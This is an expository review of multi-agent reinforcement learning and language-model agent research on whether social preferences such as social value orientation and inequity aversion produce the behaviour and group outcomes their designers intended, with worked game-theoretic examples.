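# Whether AI agents' learned social preferences match the values their designers specified

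## Background: when an agent's behaviour matches the values it was given

In research on artificial agents, a social preference is a concern for what other agents receive, or for how a group divides its rewards. For example, five agents might share a river and an orchard. Each apple an agent picks earns it one point. Waste builds up in the river, and apples grow only while the water is fairly clean, but cleaning it earns nothing. The designer wants the group to prosper and has told every agent to care about the other four.

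The instruction could fail in three ways. The designer may have written down the wrong goal, since "care about the others" could mean raising their total, helping the poorest or keeping everybody level. An agent may not do what the instruction asks, and may have learned to linger in the orchard. Even if all five agents do as they were told, they may end up with few apples, or with plenty for some and none for the rest. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) asks similar questions about AI systems in general: whether there is a well-defined target, whether a system can reliably meet it, and whether that is enough once many systems interact. Großmann's answers are all pessimistic, but he accepts that systems can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The river and the orchard are about as narrow and restricted as conditions get,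 so they are a reasonable place to start.

### Games, dilemmas and equilibria

The five agents are playing a game in the technical sense, because each agent's payoff depends on what all of them do. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes pure-motive games, in which the players' interests agree or conflict completely, from mixed-motive games, in which they partly agree and partly conflict. The agents' game is mixed-motive because all five benefit when apples grow, but each does better if another agent does the cleaning.

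The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard small example. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1, when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can better meet its own objective by changing only its own strategy.

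A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player has a reason to defect, but everyone is worse off if they all do. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines it for any number of players. Each player must get a higher payoff when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects (3 versus 1 in a Prisoner's Dilemma) or when they cooperate alone among defectors (3 versus 0). Players must also have a motive to defect, which can be fear, when defecting is better than being the lone cooperator (1 versus 0), or greed, when exploiting cooperators is better than joining them (5 versus 3). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, which complicates a designer's task because a preference that penalises an agent only for being ahead of others removes the greed but not the fear.

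Social preferences enter the definition of equilibrium through the words "by its own objective". McKee and colleagues borrow from social psychology a distinction between the given matrix, which holds the payoffs set by the rules, and the effective matrix, which holds the same outcomes as a player values them. If A cares only about B's payoff, A values the top row of the table at 3 and 5 and the bottom row at 0 and 1, so cooperating becomes the better choice whatever B does. The given matrix stays the same, and researchers usually still use it to score the result.

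### Agents that learn by reward and agents built on language models

Many of the agents in this field acquire their behaviour by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes part of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many episodes (complete rounds of the game) a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so as to raise the expected sum of rewards

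$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. When a designer adds a social preference, the reward splits into two parts. The game reward is what the environment pays, such as a point for an apple. The social term depends on other agents' rewards or on a moral rule. The algorithm works on the sum of the two, so an agent with a heavy social term can collect hardly any apples and still do very well by its own objective.

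Learning is harder when several agents learn at once. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that the other agents are part of each agent's environment, so the environment changes as they learn, a problem called non-stationarity. A response that worked well with the other agents may work poorly once they have changed, and learning can leave the whole group worse off. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained selfish agents on a shared stock of apples. At one stage of training, the agents collected less than half of what they had gathered when moving at random.

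A language-model agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Software describes the situation to the model in words and turns the model's answer into a move. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), for example, a population of agents all run on the same model. At each step the experimenters pick one agent at random, tell it the opinions of all the others and ask which of two opinions it supports. A designer can give such an agent a social preference through further training or through a persona instruction, a piece of text such as "you only care about fairness". A persona instruction provides no formula for checking the agent's choices, and the model already has habits from its earlier training before it receives the instruction.

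### Cleanup and Harvest

The river and the orchard come from Cleanup, one of two grid games that researchers often use. In the version of Hughes and colleagues, five agents move about a grid, and each can see a window of 15 by 15 squares. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and at high levels none grow at all. Every episode starts with the river too dirty for apples, so no agent can eat until at least one has cleaned. The cleaning action reaches only a short distance, so an agent must leave the orchard to clean. Clean water is a public good, since one agent does the work of providing it and all of them benefit, including those that never clean.

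Harvest requires restraint rather than work, because apples regrow only where other apples remain nearby. In Hughes and colleagues' version, a picked apple returns with probability 0.05 per step if three or more others lie within two squares, 0.02 if there are two, 0.005 if there is one, and never if there are none. On average, an apple therefore returns after 20 steps if it has three or more neighbours and after 200 if it has one. A bare area stays bare until the episode ends at step 1,000. Each agent gains by taking the next apple at once, but the group gains if all of them leave some. McKee and colleagues use a variant, HarvestPatch, that places the apples in separate patches, so eating the last apple in a patch destroys that patch permanently, however many apples remain elsewhere.

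Both games include a punishment beam. An agent that hits another with it loses 1 point, and the target loses 50. Each hit therefore lowers the group's total by the value of 51 apples, so a group that protects its apples by constantly punishing can still score very low. In the original Harvest of Perolat and colleagues, a hit took no points from either agent but removed the target from play for 25 steps, so totals from the two versions are not comparable.

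### The specification gap, the behaviour gap and the outcome gap

A specification is the formula, instruction or set of training examples by which a designer gives an agent a social preference. A *specification gap* is a difference between the preference the designer meant to specify and the one actually specified. A *behaviour gap* is a difference between how an individual agent should act under the specification and how it does act. An *outcome gap* is a difference between the group result the designer expected and the one the agents produce together. Each gap can occur without the others, as the river example shows.

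Suppose a designer wants no agent to fall far behind the rest, but writes a formula that rewards every agent for the group's total. On an easy map, the agents take turns cleaning the river and finish with about the same number of apples, as the designer expected. The only problem is a specification gap between what the designer wants and what the formula rewards. It will stay hidden until someone tries a map where the total is highest when one agent cleans the river all day and eats nothing.

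A behaviour gap can occur on its own. Suppose the formula is right and requires each agent to go to the river whenever the waste passes a certain level. One agent regularly goes late and another goes early. Both depart from their specification, but their errors cancel, so the orchard grows as planned and everyone gets the planned share.

An outcome gap can arise when a designer wants each of five agents to care only about the others, specifies exactly that, and gets agents that comply. All five clean the river. The orchard fills with apples, but nobody picks them, because an apple that one agent eats does nothing for the other four. No agent can do better by its own objective by changing its behaviour alone, so the group is in an equilibrium with a total reward of zero.

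The three gaps can be distinguished only if the designer decides in advance what each agent should value and what the group should achieve. Otherwise, one might argue that the last case is a specification gap because the designer never meant five agents to starve beside full trees. As Großmann discusses, an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the person would have endorsed. Unless somebody fixes which one counts before looking at the result, almost any bad result can be called "unintended". The group's outcome, whether good or bad, also does not prove whether every agent complied with the values it was given.

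In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) also give a mathematical argument for treating individual and group failures separately. They model people who each hand a decision to an agent, and distinguish problems of control, where an agent departs from its own principal's wishes, from problems of cooperation, where the agents do badly together. They divide each into alignment (how similar the preferences are) and capabilities (how well the players act on them), and prove that one can fix any three of these four measures and still find a game in which the fourth takes any value from 0 to 1. They also construct two-player games with a single equilibrium in which each agent wants exactly what its principal wants and plays without error, yet the equilibrium falls short of the best outcome by as close to 100% as one likes. The shortfall in the Prisoner's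 Dilemma above is 40%, because the equilibrium gives an average of 1 and the best outcome an average of 3, on a scale from 0 to 5. The proofs don't establish how often such games occur. The agents in these games also serve different people, whereas a single designer sets the preferences of all five agents at the river.

Work on language models makes much the same division. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) distinguishes misspecified rewards and unintended goals, which are failures of a single agent, from the depletion of a shared reserve by withdrawals that each make sense for the agent making them. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare teams with single agents and conclude that "alignment does not compose by default".

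### Measuring what a group achieves

The commonest measure is the collective return, the sum of all agents' game rewards over an episode. It leaves out the social term, and rightly, since otherwise a designer could improve the score just by writing a more generous formula. For the division of rewards, researchers use an equality score based on the Gini coefficient, an economist's measure of inequality. Hughes and colleagues define it for $N$ agents with returns $R^1, \dots, R^N$ as

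$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R^i - R^j|}{2N\sum_{i} R^i}.$$

The formula adds up the differences between all pairs of agents, scales them by the total and subtracts the result from 1. The median return is what the middle agent gets, and the lowest return is what the worst-off agent gets. Invented results for five agents show how far these measures can diverge.

| Apples per agent | Collective return | Equality | Median return | Lowest return |
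|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 1.0 | 20 | 20 |
| 35, 35, 35, 35, 0 | 140 | 0.8 | 35 | 0 |
| 150, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 150 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

The third group has the highest collective return of the four groups, but four of its members have nothing. McKee and colleagues warn that the total "can mask high levels of inequality", so they use the median. The median reveals the inequality in the third group but not in the second, where one agent in five starves even though both the total and the median are higher than in the first group. Only the lowest return in the second group shows that an agent is starving.

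Equality misleads in the other direction. The last group scores a perfect 1.0 with almost no apples. This problem also arises in practice. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), an experiment with human players drawing on a common pool, reports that inequality is lowest after a collapse, when nobody gets anything. The minimum score for five agents is normally 0.2, not 0, as the third row shows, but the score stops making sense if fines push some returns below zero. For example, returns of 10, 10, 10, 10 and −39 give an equality score of −38.2.

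Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can adequately track a group with mixed motives. They add measures of sustainability (how late in the episode, on average, agents collect their rewards) and peace (how much of the time agents are unaffected by the beam). Later work also uses several measures. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), for example, reports the share of cooperators, the average resources and the Gini coefficient.

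All of these describe the group. Finding a behaviour gap requires watching individuals, for instance by counting how much waste each agent clears or how often it spares the last apple of a patch. It also requires varying the other agents in the game. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes tests that keep the game the same but replace some of the players with agents that the tested ones never met in training. The tested agents may be the majority, with a few strangers among them, or visitors in an established group. In another test every player is a copy of the same agent, which shows what happens when everyone behaves the same way. Five copies of an agent that has learned only to pick apples get nothing in Cleanup, although one such agent may look excellent beside two diligent cleaners.

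### Kinds of evidence

Game theory shows what follows if agents have exactly the stated preferences and play an equilibrium, but it cannot show that real learners will meet those conditions. Simulations with reinforcement learners can test this, because the social term is a known formula that researchers can compare directly with what each agent does, though only in small worlds and for one training method at a time. Experiments with language models that have been instructed or trained come closer to the systems people actually use, but when the specification is in words, researchers must decide what the words call for before they can measure any departure from them. Groups of language models given no social preference provide a baseline for the effects of interaction alone. Experiments with people who design or instruct agents bear most directly on the specification gap, because nearly all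 the other work assumes that the designer's meaning is known.

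## The formulas for social preferences and what game theory predicts from them

To use game theory to predict how an agent with a social preference will act, we have to write the preference as a formula that turns everyone's rewards into a single number for the agent to maximise. Researchers use several such formulas, and some that sound alike and even share a label lead to different equilibria, even in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. The thresholds for that game and the numerical examples below are original calculations from the published formulas, not results from the papers.

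### From the given matrix to the effective matrix

The distinction between a given and an effective matrix comes from the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut, whose theory McKee and colleagues adopt. An outcome transformation converts the given matrix into the effective one, cell by cell. For each cell, the player computes how much it values the combination of its own payoff and the other player's. The four results make up its effective matrix, and the search for equilibria then proceeds as usual with these values.

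A competitive player, for example, might value each outcome at its own payoff minus the other player's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both worth 0, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5, and cooperating with a defector is worth −5. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, as it is for a selfish player, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching them play this game.

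### A weighted sum of rewards

The simplest transformation adds the other agents' rewards to the agent's own. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use the formula

$$U_i = r_i\cos\theta + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta.$$

Here $U_i$ is what agent $i$ maximises, $r_i$ is its own game reward, $\bar r_{-i}$ is the mean game reward of the other agents, and $\theta$ is the agent's social value orientation (SVO), an angle that sets the relative weights of $r_i$ and $\bar r_{-i}$. At 0° the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so the agent is selfish. At 45° the two weights are equal, and at 90° only the others' rewards count.

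In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if B cooperates, A gets $3\cos\theta + 3\sin\theta$ by cooperating and $5\cos\theta$ by defecting. Cooperating is better if $3\sin\theta > 2\cos\theta$, or $\tan\theta > 2/3$, which is an angle above about 33.7°. If B defects, A gets $5\sin\theta$ by cooperating and $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$ by defecting, so cooperating is better if $\tan\theta > 1/4$, an angle above about 14.0°. Cooperating requires less concern for B when B defects, because A gives up only 1 point instead of 2 and B gains 4 points instead of 3.

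Defection therefore dominates below 14.0°, and cooperation dominates above 33.7°. Between the two angles, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. Suppose agents A and B both have an SVO of 20°. A values mutual cooperation at 3.85 and exploiting B at 4.70, so it defects if B cooperates. It values being exploited at 1.71 and mutual defection at 1.28, so it cooperates if B defects. In the two stable outcomes, one agent gets 5 points and the other gets nothing, yet the exploited agent still prefers not to switch to defection. In a third equilibrium, both agents randomise, cooperating about a third of the time and averaging 1.9 points each. If a designer gives both agents the same mild concern for each other, expecting mild mutual kindness, one could end up persistently exploiting the other even though both follow their specification perfectly.

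In larger groups, the formula's use of the mean affects how much weight each of the other agents gets. With five agents, an SVO of 45° gives an agent's own reward the same weight as the average of the other four, so each of the others counts a quarter as much as the agent itself. An agent that weighted all five equally would need $\tan\theta = 4$, an angle of about 76°. The phrase "equal weight on self and others" could describe either angle.

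### Inequity aversion

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula in which agents dislike differences. As Hughes and colleagues give it, for $N$ players,

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i\,\frac{\sum_{j:\,r_j > r_i}(r_j - r_i)}{N-1} - \beta_i\,\frac{\sum_{j:\,r_i > r_j}(r_i - r_j)}{N-1}.$$

The first sum runs over the players who have more than agent $i$, and $\alpha_i$ sets how averse the agent is to being behind them. Hughes and colleagues compare this aversion to envy. The second sum runs over the players who have less, and $\beta_i$ sets how averse the agent is to being ahead of them, which resembles guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that $\alpha$ is usually larger than $\beta$ in people, although Hughes and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed.

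With two players, mutual cooperation is worth 3 and mutual defection is worth 1, since neither involves any inequality. An agent that exploits the other is 5 points ahead and values the outcome at $5 - 5\beta$, while its victim values it at $-5\alpha$. Cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good as defecting if $3 \geq 5 - 5\beta$, so once the guilt weight β reaches 0.4, greed is no longer a reason to defect and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection stays an equilibrium at every setting, because an agent that cooperates alone gets zero or less instead of 1. Envy strengthens this fear of being exploited, since a higher α lowers the victim's value.

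Two agents with a β above 0.4 can therefore end up in either equilibrium, depending on what each expects the other to do. With α at 0 and β at 0.6, an agent should cooperate if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to cooperate. Raising α to 1 increases that threshold to about 86%. A designer who raises both α and β to make outcomes fairer may get equal payoffs through mutual defection.

Hughes and colleagues point out that the formula applies directly only to games without a changing state, such as a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Harvest or Cleanup, agents collect apples at different moments, and a comparison at each step would show large inequalities that mean nothing. Hughes and colleagues therefore replace the rewards inside the two sums with running totals that fade,

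$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t,$$

where $e_j^t$ is agent $j$'s smoothed reward at step $t$, γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting that controls how fast old rewards fade. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9, and A eats an apple one step before B does, A's total has faded to 0.9 when B's reaches 1. The gap at that step is 0.1 instead of 1. The agents also observe everybody's smoothed rewards.

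Thresholds derived from a small payoff table do not carry over to grid games. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, values at which defection still dominates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The grid games have many rounds and let agents punish each other, so envy can motivate punishment, which the table does not allow.

### A target for the division of rewards

McKee and colleagues also give their agents an SVO in degrees, but they use it differently. They first compute a reward angle from what the group actually receives,

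$$\theta(\vec R) = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right),$$

where $\vec R$ is the list of everybody's rewards. The angle is 0° if agent $i$ has everything, 45° if it has as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it has nothing while they have something. The agent then loses reward in proportion to the distance between this angle and its target, $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$:

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta(\vec R)\right|.$$

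The weight $w$ sets the size of the penalty. The agent's own reward counts in full whatever the target, so even an agent with a target of 90° is rewarded for the apples it collects.

With a target of 45° in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection carry no penalty because both divide the rewards equally, so they are worth 3 and 1. When one player exploits the other, the winner's angle is 0° and the loser's is 90°. Both are 45° off target, which is π/4 or about 0.785 radians, so the winner's value is $5 - 0.785w$ and the loser's is $-0.785w$. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if $3 \geq 5 - 0.785w$, which requires $w$ to be at least about 2.55. Mutual defection is again an equilibrium however large $w$ is.

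McKee and colleagues used much smaller weights, 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup, but these aren't directly comparable because their penalty applies at each of 1,000 steps. At $w = 0.2$, an agent that stayed 45° off target for a whole episode would lose 157 points, the reward from 157 apples. They chose the weights by testing several on populations made up entirely of altruists and keeping those that gave the highest collective return. Because of this selection, a high return from those altruists is weaker evidence that the target angle alone produces it.

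### Why two agents labelled "45°" can differ

The effective matrices show the difference. Each of the last four columns gives the value that A places on an outcome.

| A's move, B's move | Game rewards (A, B) | Weighted sum, 20° | Weighted sum, 45° | Inequity aversion, α = 0.5, β = 0.6 | Target angle 45°, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3.85 | 4.24 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 1.71 | 3.54 | −2.5 | −2.36 |
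| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 4.70 | 3.54 | 2 | 2.64 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1.28 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

Under the weighted sum, an agent at 45° cooperates whatever its partner does, but under the target angle it cooperates only if it expects its partner to cooperate too. If its weight $w$ is below 2.55, the target-angle agent never cooperates. It is more like an inequity-averse agent than like the weighted-sum agent, and in this game it is exactly an inequity-averse agent with α and β both equal to $\pi w/20$.

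With two players, the weighted sum at 45° ranks outcomes by their total and ignores how the players divide it, while the target angle rewards an even split. Suppose an agent has 1 point and can choose, at no cost to itself, whether its partner gets 1 or 5. The weighted-sum agent chooses 5. The target-angle agent chooses 1, because the larger gift would move the division about 34° off target. If its partner already had 5 points, it would destroy 4 of them if it could. A designer who asked for a "prosocial" agent might want one of these agents and strongly object to the other.

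The effect of the weight $w$ also depends on the unit the program uses for angles. The penalty for a miss of 45° is $0.785w$ in radians and $45w$ in degrees, so the same weight could represent a faint preference or an overwhelming one.

### Pure altruists and the last apple

More concern for others does not always lead to better outcomes. The five altruists left their orchard unpicked, and two agents can likewise leave a single apple untaken if both have an SVO of 90° under the weighted sum. Each agent may take the apple or leave it, and if both reach for it, each gets it half the time.

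If B leaves the apple, A's choice makes no difference to A, because B gets nothing either way. If B takes it, A would rather leave it, because also trying to take it would halve B's chances. Leaving the apple is therefore never worse than taking it, and both agents leaving it is an equilibrium in which nobody eats. The outcomes in which one agent takes the apple are also equilibria, but the agents' preferences don't lead them there.

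A small amount of self-interest removes the bad equilibrium. At 89°, an agent that takes an apple its partner has left gains $\cos 89°$, or about 0.017, rather than nothing. A perfectly rational agent would act on this small advantage, but a learning algorithm might take a long time to find it among noisier rewards. The target-angle formula has a different problem, because when neither agent has any reward, the reward angle is the arctangent of 0/0. This is undefined, so the program must assign a value.

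### Altruism and the worst equilibrium

The apple is a contrived example, but Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, prove results for whole classes of games. They work mostly with costs, which players want to keep low. Player $i$ minimises

$$C_i^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha_i)\,C_i + \alpha_i\,C,$$

where $C_i$ is its own cost, $C$ is the social cost (usually everybody's costs added up) and $\alpha_i$ is its level of altruism. This α has nothing to do with Fehr and Schmidt's. Since $C$ includes the player's own cost, an "entirely altruistic" player with α = 1 weighs everybody equally, itself included. It corresponds to an SVO of 45° in a two-player game, not to the selfless agents beside the apple.

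Their measure is the price of anarchy, the social cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium has the lowest possible social cost. Like the collective return, the measure excludes the altruistic terms. The table gives the worst case over all games in each class when every player has the same α.

| Class of game | What the players do | α = 0 | α = 1 |
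|---|---|---|---|
| Fair cost-sharing, *n* players | Choose facilities and split the cost of each with its other users | *n* | unbounded |
| Linear congestion | Choose routes or machines that slow down as more players use them | 2.5 | 3 |
| Valid utility | Choose resources whose total value depends on everything chosen, with diminishing returns | 2 | 2 |
| Symmetric singleton linear congestion | Choose one machine each, all from the same list | 1.33 | 1 |

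Altruism makes the worst case worse in the first two classes, doesn't change it in the third and improves it in the fourth. Chen and colleagues say the harm arises because one player's move affects many others. An altruist cares about those effects, so it may refuse a move that a selfish player would make, which can make a bad arrangement stable.

A variant of their cost-sharing example shows how altruism can keep players in a costly outcome. Five players share a facility that costs 9, so each pays 1.8. A second facility costs only 1. A selfish player who switches alone pays 1 instead of 1.8, so it switches, the others follow, and the social cost falls to 1. Now suppose that every player has α = 0.5, so it weights its own cost and the social cost equally. Staying gives a player a weighted cost of $0.5 \times 1.8 + 0.5 \times 9 = 5.4$. If it switches alone, the other four still need the expensive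 facility and the social cost rises to 10, so its weighted cost is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 10 = 5.5$. No player benefits from switching alone, so all five stay, at nine times the necessary cost.

Players can also get stuck in valid utility games, though less severely. In an example from Chen and colleagues, player 1 must occupy place 1 or place 2, player 2 may occupy place 1 or stay out, and the group earns a point for each place occupied. If player 1 is at place 1 and player 2 stays out, the group earns 1 when it could earn 2. Player 1 would add nothing by moving to place 2, and player 2 would add nothing by joining player 1 at place 1. The total rises only if both move, so caring about it gives neither player a reason to move first.

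For the best equilibrium in cost-sharing games, however, Chen and colleagues prove that the cost is at most $(1-\alpha)H_n + \alpha$ times the minimum, where $H_n$ is the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$. With five players, this limit falls from 2.28 for selfish players to 1 for fully altruistic ones. In linear congestion games, the limit falls from 2 to 1. In both classes, altruism can therefore make both a much better result and a much worse one stable, and which one a group reaches will depend on where it starts and how it learns.

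These results assume that α lies between 0 and 1 and that the social cost is no more than the sum of the players' own costs. They are worst cases over every game in a class, so they may not reflect what happens in a typical game. The figures for the first three classes apply to Nash equilibria and also to learners whose long-run average cost, including the altruistic part, is no higher than any single fixed choice would have given them. The improvement in the last class holds only if players do not randomise. If five players each pick one of five identical machines at random, they are in equilibrium at any level of altruism, and their expected social cost is 9, compared with 5 if each used a different machine.

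### Stag Hunts and the effect of one prosocial learner

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) is about the choice between a good and a bad equilibrium. In a Stag Hunt, two players do well if both hunt a stag, but one who hunts alone gets hurt, and either can forage for a safe payoff instead. The game has two equilibria, a good one where both hunt and a bad one where both forage. For the inequity-averse agents with a β of 0.6, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a game of this kind.

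Peysakhovich and Lerer define an agent's utility as $(1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j$, where $R_i$ is its own reward and $R_j$ is its partner's. In this third meaning of α, 0.5 gives both rewards equal weight and 1 makes the agent selfless. They prove that raising either player's α widens the range of starting beliefs from which the players end up hunting. If just one player's α is above some level, both players reach the good equilibrium, in which both hunt, from any starting beliefs except complete certainty that the other will forage.

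Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments used 2 points each for a joint hunt, 1 for foraging whatever the partner does, and a varying penalty for hunting alone. If that penalty is −2, a selfish player hunts only if $2p - 2(1-p) \geq 1$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to its partner hunting, so $p$ must be at least 75%. A player with α = 0.5 values a failed hunt by either player at −0.5, and it hunts if $p$ is at least 37.5%. To hunt even when it expects its partner to forage, it would need α = 1, but Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against going so high. An agent with α up to 0.5 gives up reward only when doing so raises the total, while an agent with α close to 1 may learn behaviour that is bad for itself and for the group. At the levels they recommend, a prosocial agent makes a joint hunt more likely in this game but does not guarantee one.

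The simulations were consistent with this. In the two-player game, making one learner prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. Getting everybody to hunt was harder in larger groups. With five agents in a star, where four deal only with the one in the middle, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everybody would hunt. When all five dealt with each other, making one agent prosocial had little effect.

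In the weak-link game, five players each choose an effort level. Higher effort lowers a player's own payoff, and each player receives a benefit that depends on the lowest effort in the group. Coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial, because even an agent that cares about the others has no reason to raise its effort alone. If everyone is at level 2 and one agent moves to 3, its own payoff falls and the others gain nothing, since the lowest effort is still 2.

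Two grid games show that outcomes depend on how agents learn as well as on the payoffs. In one, picking a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, while picking a ripe plant gives 2 points to both agents. Having a single prosocial agent helped in this game because untrained agents often come across ripe plants by accident, and once one agent waits, the other soon learns to wait too. In the other game, a stag chases the nearest agent. Early in training, the chased agent keeps meeting the stag alone, so it learns to avoid the stag even if it is prosocial.

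The proof assumes that both players adjust their beliefs in the right direction as they watch each other, and that every pair of strategies forms a Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a prosocial agent may be exploited in a social dilemma, and that a selfish agent does better with a partner that cannot adapt. They add that when an agent has little influence on others' rewards, including those rewards makes its learning signal noisier and may slow its learning.

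### How much reward agents must share

A designer who wants cooperation to be the better choice whatever the others do can ask for the smallest amount of concern that achieves it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) answer this for agents that sign a contract to share their rewards. Each agent keeps a proportion $s$ and divides the rest equally among the others, so with $n$ agents it ends up with

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

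The largest $s$ at which cooperation becomes dominant is the game's symmetrical self-interest level. A high level means the agents need to share only a little. For the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, cooperation is the better response to a cooperator when $3 > 5s$ and to a defector when $5(1-s) > 1$. The first condition is stricter, so the level is 0.6. Willis and colleagues use a milder version in which exploitation yields 4 instead of 5, which raises the level to 0.75.

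A contract moves real rewards between agents, while a social preference changes only what an agent maximises. Both use the weighted sum, but with different weights. If an agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward, the corresponding SVO angle $\theta$ is given by $\tan\theta = (1-s)/s$. Keeping 60% corresponds to an SVO of 33.7°, the angle above which cooperation dominated.

Agents must share more of their rewards in larger groups if each act of cooperation benefits everybody a little. In the milder game, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the others 3 points in total. Agents can keep at most 75% of their rewards in a group of two, 43% in a group of five and 25% in a group of ten. If each agent's cooperation helps just one neighbour, however, only that neighbour needs to share with it, and agents can keep up to 75% in a group of any size.

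Equal sharing also cannot determine which player should take which role, however much the players share. In one three-player game from the same paper, the total payoff is 6 if all three cooperate, 7 if exactly two do, and 5 if only one does. With enough sharing, all three outcomes with one defector become equilibria, but nothing determines who defects, because the game and the contract treat the players alike. A social preference that was the same for all of them would do so too. Willis and colleagues solve the problem by choosing the defector in advance and giving the players unequal contracts. Cleanup also calls for different roles, with some agents at the river and others in the orchard, so a designer who gives five agents the same preference may leave it unclear which agents should do which job.

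The method assumes that the agents are rational, can make binding agreements and value the same currency equally. It is meant to maximize the total reward, not to divide it fairly. It also works only for games small enough to write out as a table, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate the level by training agents. They start with agents that have learned to be selfish, gradually increase how much the agents share, and look for the largest $s$ at which the total reward is not significantly below the highest they measured. In one game with seven agents, the average total was 295 when the agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%. Each setting had only five training runs, but the jump suggests that trained agents can have thresholds too.

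Greater concern for others can also increase cooperation in stages. In an example from the same paper, players each have a dollar that they can put into a public fund, which multiplies the first part of each player's contribution by more than the rest and pays everyone an equal share. If there are five players and the fund triples the first 50 cents from each and doubles the rest, each player contributes nothing when keeping more than 60% of their rewards, 50 cents when keeping between 40% and 60%, and the whole dollar when keeping less than 40%.

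### Inferring a preference from choices

The predictions above derive behaviour from a known formula. Someone who sees only the behaviour has to infer the preference behind it, and several preferences usually fit. For example, an agent that cooperates with a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma could have any weighted-sum angle above 33.7°, any β above 0.4, or a 45° target with any weight above 2.55. Observing more rounds of the same choice would not narrow down the possibilities.

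Different payoffs can distinguish between the formulas. In the table, an agent chooses between two divisions of reward, and the other party makes no choice. Each division lists the agent's own reward first.

| Choice | Selfish | Weighted sum, 45° | Inequity aversion, α = β = 0.5 | Target angle 45°, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) or (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| (0, 5) or (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 5) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
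| (30, 30) or (50, 0) | (50, 0) | (30, 30) | (30, 30) | (50, 0) |

The first choice separates only the selfish agent from the rest. The second identifies the agent that will accept a loss to raise the total. The third repeats the first with ten times the stakes, and the target-angle agent switches to exploitation. Its penalty depends on how the points are divided, not on how many there are, so the penalty stays at 2.36 points while the gain from exploitation grows from 2 points to 20. A designer who rescaled a game's rewards without rescaling $w$ would change the agent's behaviour in the same way.

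One can measure how strong a preference is by raising the payoff of the selfish option until the agent chooses it. Given a choice between (3, 3) and $(x, 0)$, a weighted-sum agent at 45° switches to the second option once $x$ passes 6, and one at 60° switches at about 8.2. But an inequity-averse agent with β = 0.5 also switches at 6, so a single switching point is not enough to identify which formula the agent follows. The tests must include cases where the agent is behind as well as ahead.

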